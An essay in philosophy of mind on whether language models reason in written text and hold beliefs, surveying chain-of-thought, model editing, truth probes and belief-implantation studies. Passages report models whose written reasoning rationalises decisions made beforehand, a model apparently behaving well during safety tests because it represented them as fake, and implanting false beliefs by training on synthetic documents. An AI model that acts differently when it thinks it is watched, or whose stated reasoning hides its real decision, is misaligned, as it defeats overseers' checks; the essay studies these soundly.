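The vectors inside GPT-OSS have at best an approximate symbolic structure, but the text it reads and writes consists of exact symbols. Researchers who search a network's vectors for a language of thought may therefore need to look at the text instead. On this view, the words in the text are the classical symbols, and the network is the mechanism that operates on them.

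Text has classical constituents in the strictest sense. Because a model's vocabulary is fixed, any two tokens are either of the same type or of different types. If a model writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is literally part of the sequence, and the same word occurs in "Mary loves John". (Some tokens are only fragments of words, but the words they form are parts of the text too.)

Language models also use text that they have written themselves. Many write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and they read these steps back much as a Turing machine reads its tape. However, a language model can take in the whole sequence at once and can normally only add to the end, whereas a Turing machine scans one square at a time and can erase what is written there.

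A language model can use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens as well as the text itself. But these vectors pass information only to higher layers. For example, layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 12 computed. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only through a token that the model writes. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model therefore has to write intermediate results as text.

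### Arithmetic with pencil and paper

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar account of human reasoning. They wanted to explain how people could do arithmetic and logic if their brains were neural networks that mainly recognise patterns. One of their examples was 343 × 822. Few people can see the answer at once, but anyone who has learned the method can write one number above the other, see that 3 × 2 is 6, and put a 6 in the right-hand column. The page has now changed, and the person can see what to do next:

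```
     343
   × 822
     686
    6860
  274400
  281946
```

Each step needs only pattern recognition, and the symbols are on the paper. Rumelhart and his colleagues suspected that this was the main kind of symbol processing people do. On this account, people do simple sums in their heads by imagining the page, an ability that depends on experience with real notation. Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) similarly suggests that a network's memory and linguistic processes together produce behaviour that looks like applying rules in sequence.

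The account is convincing for long multiplication, which people learn with symbols on paper, but less convincing for thoughts that need no notation. Children of two and a half can find a reward by process of elimination, and so can a parrot, although neither has learned to write out an argument.

### Language as a medium for reasoning

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2025) concludes from the success of language models that neural networks are powerful processors, as connectionists had claimed, and that natural language, a symbolic system, is a powerful medium for reasoning.

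Language models can draw sensible conclusions about many subjects, such as physics, numbers and people's motives, but he argues that no network trained without language can reason so widely, even if it plays Go or recognises faces extremely well. He attributes this difference to the way language leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes predicting what happens next a small enough problem for a network to solve. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's clothes and the weather, and a system predicting what happens next in it has to deal with all of that detail.

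Rothschild was describing the systems of mid-2025. He says that a network trained without any language would refute his view if, for example, it could continue videos sensibly, with a good grasp of causes and people's goals.

Even if Rothschild is right about the difference, the format of language may not fully explain it. Text also contains the results of centuries of human reasoning, which videos of streets and kitchens mostly lack. Rothschild accepts that a language model cannot learn the language without also learning a great deal about the world from it. To separate the effects of format and content, researchers would need to give networks the same information in different formats, which is hard when one format is a video and the other a sentence.

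He is cautious about humans, who learn about objects and causes before they can speak. He thinks language makes some inferences easier for them but is not necessary for thought in general. His best example is counting, since people seem to need number words or other symbols to understand exact quantities above three.

Rothschild's argument is mainly about training on text, so it would apply even to a model that answered every question immediately. Such a model would have learned from symbols, but all its reasoning steps would be in its activations. The claim that models reason in text depends more on what they gain from writing the steps down.

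### Why written steps make a transformer more powerful

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone gives a model a list of swaps and asks whether the cups end up in their original order. A model that writes down each arrangement needs to make only one swap at a time:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 and 3 | BCADE |
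| 3 and 5 | BCEDA |
| 1 and 4 | DCEBA |

The answer is no. Five objects can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so this is a machine with 120 states, and each swap takes it from one state to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate any machine with a finite number of states by writing one token for each item in the input and one more for the answer. At each step, attention retrieves the next item from the input, and a feedforward network inside the transformer combines it with the previous state to give the next one.

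A transformer that has to answer immediately can use only its fixed number of layers, however long the input is. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such transformer can simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal extend the method to Turing machines. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Since the transformer cannot erase anything, it finds the current contents of a square by looking for the most recent token that changed them. What a transformer can do in principle depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length n:

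| Written steps | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 items) | At most slightly more than with no steps |
| Proportional to n | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

These proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. They show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that written steps also let limited-precision transformers solve problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

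The proofs also don't require the written tokens to mean anything to a human reader. A model could write X17 for the arrangement BCADE, as long as its later steps treated X17 as that arrangement. So even if written steps help a model, they may not mean what they appear to mean.

### Mazes with the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network needs meaningful steps by training transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes. For each maze, the training data included a trace, a written record of how the standard search algorithm A\* had found the path. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and chooses the one with the lowest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with. Because the notation has exact rules,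 a program can check every line.

The researchers trained one network on the right trace for each maze and another on traces from unrelated mazes. Both learned from 500,000 mazes and the correct paths through them. A third network learned from the paths alone. They then tested the networks on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind:

| Traces in the training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct answers |
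|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| From the right maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

On cave-like mazes, which can contain loops, the network trained on the wrong traces reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on the right traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the second network's accuracy to 89.1% as well, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

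The wrong traces helped even though they described the search of another maze. The initial training did not train the network to hide information about the present maze in its trace, since the traces it copied were unrelated to that maze. Its information about the maze was therefore probably in its activations. The extra tokens may have allowed more computation or made training easier, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

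When the researchers mixed right and wrong traces in a smaller training set, a few wrong ones reduced accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the proportion of wrong traces grew. *Position* (2025) suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. This seems right for the mazes, but it doesn't show that meaning never matters, because a network trained on the right traces could still be using them. A more informative test would be to change one line of that network's trace and see whether the path changed to match.

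### How much written reasoning affects the answer

Larger models write their reasoning in ordinary language, where no program can check every step, so researchers have mostly asked when the answer becomes settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and a larger version of GPT-OSS on multiple-choice questions. In separate tests at various points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text so far had reached an answer.

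On questions that mainly required recall, the probe could decode the answer from the activations long before it appeared in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started lower and rose as the model wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed over time, where 0 means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident kept accuracy similar and saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions, but only 30% on the science questions.

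The written steps therefore seem to contribute more to the answer when the problem is harder, as the pencil-and-paper account would predict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found, mainly on mathematics problems, that models were rarely locked into a wrong answer from the start. This suggests that the text often does more than report a conclusion the model had already reached.

But much of the text comes too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that models typically switch from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step. Cutting off the rest shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) similarly found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after a model first reached its final answer.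 This measure is rougher, because a model could reach that answer early, abandon it and return to it later. Late steps may also be useful as checks, which change the answer only if they find a mistake.

Language models make some decisions before they write any text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would use an external tool, and in some cases the probes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. In these cases the written reasoning looks more like a rationalisation than the process by which the model decided.

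None of these results directly shows that a written step affects the answer through its content. To test this in the cup example, researchers could change BCADE to CBADE, delete everything after it, and check whether the model's next arrangement follows from the altered one. If they left the later text in place, it would still contain the old conclusion, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished chain mainly follows the answer stated there. The model could do this even if it had used every step while writing the chain.

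### Does public language need another language behind it?

The sentence "John saw the clerk with the telescope" is ambiguous about who had the telescope. Someone who reasons from it usually has one meaning in mind, so their thought seems to contain more than the sentence does. Rothschild quotes Steven Pinker's related point that because speech is slow, speakers put only a fraction of a thought into words and rely on listeners to fill in the rest. Parts of the brain can exchange far more information than speakers can, so thoughts don't have to be so brief.

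This suggests an objection to treating text as a language of thought. If something has to interpret the words before the system can reason with them, the real language of thought may be whatever the interpreter uses. Fodor held that people use English to express thoughts they already have in a mental language, and he dismissed the idea that a system could learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought.

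Rothschild replies that brevity is useful for thinking as well as for talking, because it makes inference easier. He also thinks language models show that Fodor was wrong about learning. A transformer starts with random weights and no language of thought, and it learns to reason from text.

The reply is effective against the claim that a language of thought must come first, but weaker against the claim that a trained model uses one, because training could produce structured internal representations along with the ability to read. The experiments on binding and on GPT-OSS suggest that training does produce something like them, although their structure may be non-classical. However, the interpreter need not use a second set of symbols. A Turing machine's table of rules responds to the symbols on the tape without translating them, and a network might respond to words in the same way.

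Because text can be ambiguous, it can be a complete symbol system for some calculations but only a partial record of the reasoning in others. In the cup problem, the written arrangement contains everything needed for the next step. In the telescope sentence, the words allow more than one structure, so if a model consistently reasons as if the clerk had the telescope, something in the context or the activations must determine that reading.

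The words also need a source of meaning. Millière and Buckner describe a view on which a model's text has meaning only because the model inherited its words from human writers, much as a printed book does. This view has trouble explaining names that the model introduces itself. If a model writes "let k be the number of red cups", that line gives "k" its meaning in the lines that follow, and no human writer supplied it. The maze experiments raise the opposite problem. The wrong traces had a meaning in the notation of A\*, but that meaning was unrelated to the maze the network was solving. A written step can serve as one of the model's thoughts only if the model uses it in a way that fits its meaning.

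## Whether language models have beliefs in the representational theory's sense

A language model can represent that John loves Mary without believing it. For example, it might use the representation to work out what John will do next in a story it is writing. On Fodor's account, a representation counts as a belief only if it plays the role of one, responding to evidence and guiding what the believer infers, says and does. A state with a subject, verb and object could still be a supposition or part of a plot rather than a belief.

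Even while she is asleep, Ann believes that John loves Mary. Philosophers call a lasting belief like this dispositional, and occurrent when it is active, as when Ann uses it to plan a seating chart. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would hold its dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. What a model learns during a conversation fits this division less well. If a user mentions that Alice lives in France, that information never enters the weights, but a transformer can still use it many pages later because it keeps the vectors it computed for earlier tokens.

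### Two networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no lasting beliefs. According to common sense, beliefs have meaning, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and can come and go one at a time. Henry, for example, may forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. We also assume that a belief can be active at one time and idle at another. If the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back, Clouseau may believe both that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues call this set of assumptions propositional modularity.

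They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had 16 input nodes, four hidden nodes and one output node. They encoded each sentence as a string of 0s and 1s, with 11000011 for "dogs" and 00001111 for "have fur". After training, the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

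Network A has only 68 connections (16 × 4 + 4). Each answer depends on many of them, and each connection affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network is its belief that dogs have fur, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role when the network judged that cats have fur.

They trained Network B on the same 16 sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a conventional model of memory, someone could point to the item that stores the extra sentence. The weights of Networks A and B differ in many places, but none of the differences corresponds to the belief about fish. The two networks also share no feature, describable in terms of weights and nodes, that makes both believe that dogs have fur. We ordinarily assume that everyone with this belief is alike in a way that supports predictions, but a connectionist would find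 only a miscellaneous collection of networks.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. They do not claim that memory works this way. Their conclusion also assumes that the networks model the mind itself, not just how the brain implements a symbol system.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences. A better test would be to change one answer in Network A and see what else changes. Ramsey and colleagues admit that their argument would be in serious trouble if the network turned out to store its beliefs separately in some hidden way. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still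 erase that sentence alone. A belief could likewise be functionally separate, meaning that it could be removed alone, without being stored in a single location.

Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation in the four hidden nodes when the network receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a belief lasts for years, while this pattern lasts only as long as the input. Others proposed that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues respond that the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so one disposition can't be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's two beliefs can. This is a good reply for Network A, but a larger network might use different components to recall different facts.

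Frances Egan questions whether network models of the mind imply that beliefs do not exist. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, she points out that although quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday view of tables and chairs, it does not follow that there are no tables and chairs.

### Changing one fact in a language model

Researchers now try to change individual facts in language models, which is close to the test that Network A needed. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a good edit should change only the intended fact, alter only a small set of weights, work however someone phrases the question, and leave the model's general abilities intact.

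One well-known method, ROME, edits one of the small ordinary networks inside a transformer's layers. It treats a table of weights, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key, k, is the vector for the subject of the fact, and the value, Wk, is what later layers receive. To replace the value with a new one, m, the simplest change to the weights is:

change = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

A standard example concerns Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue was French. Suppose her key is (1, 0) and the memory returns (1, 0), which leads the model to answer "French". To make it return (0, 1), for "English", the edit is:

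```
    W            change         new W
  1   0          −1   0         0   0
  0   1     +     1   0    =    1   1
```

Someone with the key (0, 1) still gets the same value, but someone with the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with hers, now gets (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). So two facts are separate only to the extent that their keys don't overlap. ROME limits these side effects by using statistics about other subjects' vectors.

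If each fact had its own location in a model, we would expect an edit to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 factual prompts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the vectors for its subject. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original vectors a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

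The tracing results did not predict where ROME edits would succeed. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that the tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

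One reason may be that ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. Tracing also measures which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas an edit changes the weights. An edit might override the old fact at a later stage without changing the original. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found where the model stored its belief.

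It is also unclear that the edit creates a new belief. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that believed she spoke English should not complete this with "English". They also asked the models whether the new statement was true. For one leading method, MEMIT, and the model Qwen2.5-7B, the results on four sets of facts were:

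| Set of facts | Gives the new answer | Also gives it after "not" | Judges the new statement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

When the researchers instead edited in the claim that her language was *not* English, the model tended to answer that it was. On the first set of facts, it made this kind of mistake 74.4% of the time. The edit seems to have linked her name to the word "English" without recording the negation. This is partly because a transformer computes its vector for "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the edited memory returns the same value in both cases, and only later processing can take account of "not".

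Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that every method collapses on every set of facts. The edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer after "not" in only 4–8% of cases on Wiki-Counterfact. Some of the errors may also reflect a general weakness with negation, which could be checked by measuring how often an unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French". The true-or-false results are harder to explain away. A model that gives the new answer when asked directly but usually rejects the same statement does not have a belief that it can use in different ways.

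Other work points in the same direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that edits become less reliable when people ask natural questions, the model answers freely, or researchers make many edits in a row. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes the problem of getting related facts right after an edit. For example, if an edit moves a footballer to a new team, facts that depend on the team should also change, but his nationality should not.

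### Implanting a belief by training

Ordinary training can produce something more like a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Llama model with 70 billion weights accept false claims, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). They compared a mechanistic editing method, a persuasive prompt, and training on 40,000 documents, written by a language model, that treated the claim as true.

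They measured "belief depth" partly by whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and they had another language model argue against the claim over four turns.

Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claim in new tasks but often stopped asserting it under pressure. Models trained on documents used it widely and usually kept asserting it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

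These results count against the view that a network cannot gain a belief separately, since the model learned a new claim in training and used it in many different tasks. But each claim was a story several paragraphs long, with supporting details and consequences, so the researchers implanted a cluster of beliefs rather than a single one. They also had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents and mark the invented ones with a tag. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

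The experiments do not address the Clouseau example. Researchers could do so by implanting the facts about the hotel and the train in one model, asking it about the butler, and then disabling each fact in turn. If the model's conclusion depended on the hotel fact in some contexts and on the train fact in others, the model would have the kind of separately active beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A.

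### Looking for truth in the activations

If active beliefs are in the activations, a model should represent the statements it accepts differently from those it rejects. Researchers look for this difference with truth probes, which they train to tell true statements from false ones. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a model's belief:

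- Accuracy: it should mostly mark true statements as true, at least on subjects the model knows about.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together logically. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

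Accuracy and use resemble the conditions for representing anything. Coherence and uniformity are more distinctive of belief, because a believer has to combine information from different subjects and avoid contradictions.

Early truth probes often failed on coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes could do well on ordinary statements but badly on their negations. One way this can happen is that the probe detects which words go together instead of which statements are true:

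| Statement | Words go together | Affirmative | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the first two rows, the columns for association and truth are identical, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements could fit its data equally well by learning either one. If it learns association, it will get every negated statement wrong. That failure would show that the probe has not found a belief, but the model might still represent truth elsewhere.

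The value for truth is the product of the other two, so no weighted sum of them can produce it, as with the colour of the discs in Othello-GPT. A linear probe that classifies all four statements correctly must therefore be reading something the model has already computed from the words and the negation. Success on mixed statements is thus much more informative than success on affirmative ones.

Slocum and colleagues tested their implanted claims with truth probes trained on general knowledge. They counted a success only when a probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Both document training and prompting usually succeeded, except with the most implausible claims. But the prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, so this kind of probe may detect what a model accepts for the sake of a conversation, as Ann could accept that the earth is flat while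 helping a friend with a novel.

They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, using 20 false claims and 20 true ones they had implanted, and 20 topics they had left alone. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes could still identify most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were plausible claims about recent events, which looked like genuine knowledge.

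Slocum and colleagues rightly warn that a detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves a claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have picked up traces of those words. These tests also involve no interventions, so they don't show whether the condition of use is met.

### Concepts available throughout the model

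A belief normally affects many kinds of thought and action. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that some of a language model's internal states are widely available in a similar way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can use. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

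To find such states, they calculated how a slight change to the vector at a given layer would affect the vectors in the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. They then applied J to a vector, h, and used the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for each word:

word scores = final step(J × h)

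The words with the highest scores are those that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from the vector's effect in one context. For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the method found "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer.

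Gurnee and colleagues report that only a few of these concepts are strongly active at a time. The model can report them, keep them active when told to, and use them in several kinds of reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. Unlike the brain's workspace, this one does not depend on signals that loop back to earlier stages. The method is limited mainly to concepts that a single token can express.

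This resembles the inferential promiscuity that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect of language-like thought. But a supposition or a goal can be just as widely available as a belief. A list of active concepts also leaves out how they combine. In Chalmers's example, if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

In one result, representations come closer to playing the role of beliefs. During safety tests, the method sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. We might expect this if the model had believed it was in a test and behaved well for that reason. But it might only have been considering the possibility, or treating the scenario as fiction.

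A clearer test could use a model that appears to have found a bug in a program. Researchers could ask it to fix the program, grade it, and predict its output. If removing one internal state changed the model's responses on all three tasks in the expected ways, and the state disappeared when the model learned that the code was correct, that state would have much of the role of a belief that the program contains a bug.

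### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to whole propositions, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. The long-term goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of the most relevant things a system believes, wants, intends or supposes. The difference between attitudes matters for safety, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start one.

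He avoids some disputes about whether AI systems have minds by using a broad notion of attitude. On this notion, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This notion requires much less than Fodor's, so a thought log could be accurate even if the system had no beliefs in Fodor's sense.

Existing methods supply different parts of a log entry:

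| Method | What it can recover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional probe | That Alice lives in France, according to the text | Whether the model believes it |
| Truth probe | Whether a given statement resembles accepted ones | Which statements the model is considering unprompted |
| Method for finding widely available concepts | That "fake" is active | What is fake, and whether the model believes it |

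*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) doubts that there is always a unique thought log to find by combining these methods. Interpretivists already accept that incompatible interpretations may work equally well, in which case the log will depend on the interpreter's choices. For example, if an AI agent deletes a file, one interpretation may be that it believed the file was a duplicate and wanted to save space, and another that it believed the file was the only copy and wanted to destroy it.

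Evidence about the agent's workings can rule out some interpretations. If the agent compared the file with another one, and swapping the result of that comparison stopped the deletion, the first explanation would be much better. Chalmers distinguishes two versions of radical interpretation, which means working out a being's attitudes from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. The objection is much stronger against Davidson's version, but it may still apply to Lewis's, because two accounts of an agent might predict the same result for every experiment but describe its attitudes differently. The abstract concludes that we should either reject interpretivism or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

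### How the answer depends on the theory of belief

Interpretivists can attribute beliefs to language models most easily. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's own beliefs and intentions could explain the reference of names that the model itself introduces. Interpretivists can accept this explanation without supposing that the model is conscious or even intelligent. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They observe first that the models answer questions, then reason that answering involves knowledge and knowledge involves belief. They prefer not to start from any theory of mind, but an interpretivist could welcome their argument.

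However, interpretivism does not justify every attribution of belief. If an edited model outputs that Darrieux's language is English, gives the same answer when "not" is added to the prompt, and then classifies the statement as false, attributing a belief to it does not help us predict its answers. The document-trained model's claim about baking is a much better candidate for a belief, because treating it as one helps us predict the model's oven code, budget and replies to critics.

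A dispositionalist can treat some cases as partial beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model fits the stereotype of the belief in some respects and not in others, and there may be nothing more to say about whether it believes the law. His stereotype for human belief also includes dispositions to feel, which a language model may lack. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief\*", to avoid the question of consciousness.

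A representationalist could appeal to fragmented belief, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do for people, and say that the model stores a separate representation for each law. To support this, she would need to find both representations and show that each affects the model's answers in the appropriate tasks.

If the weights contain no such separate states, Fodor's theory could still apply to active beliefs, the only ones for which he required an explicit representation. A model might form a representation that gravity follows an inverse cube law while it solves a problem, and otherwise have only a disposition to form it. But then none of the model's knowledge would consist of stored beliefs, although Fodor would count an ordinary person's memory that Paris is in France as a stored belief.

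To count as a belief, an active state must also have a variety of effects, as well as the right content. Othello-GPT represents the board, but it has only one task, so its record of the board cannot show that variety. Language models have many tasks, and Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the case for internal representations is good on several theories of content, but that the evidence for stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. Their caution is reasonable for a representationalist. She can accept that the document-trained model has something with many of the effects of a belief about baking, but to call it a belief in Fodor's sense she would need to identify the representation that guides the oven code, the budget and the argument.
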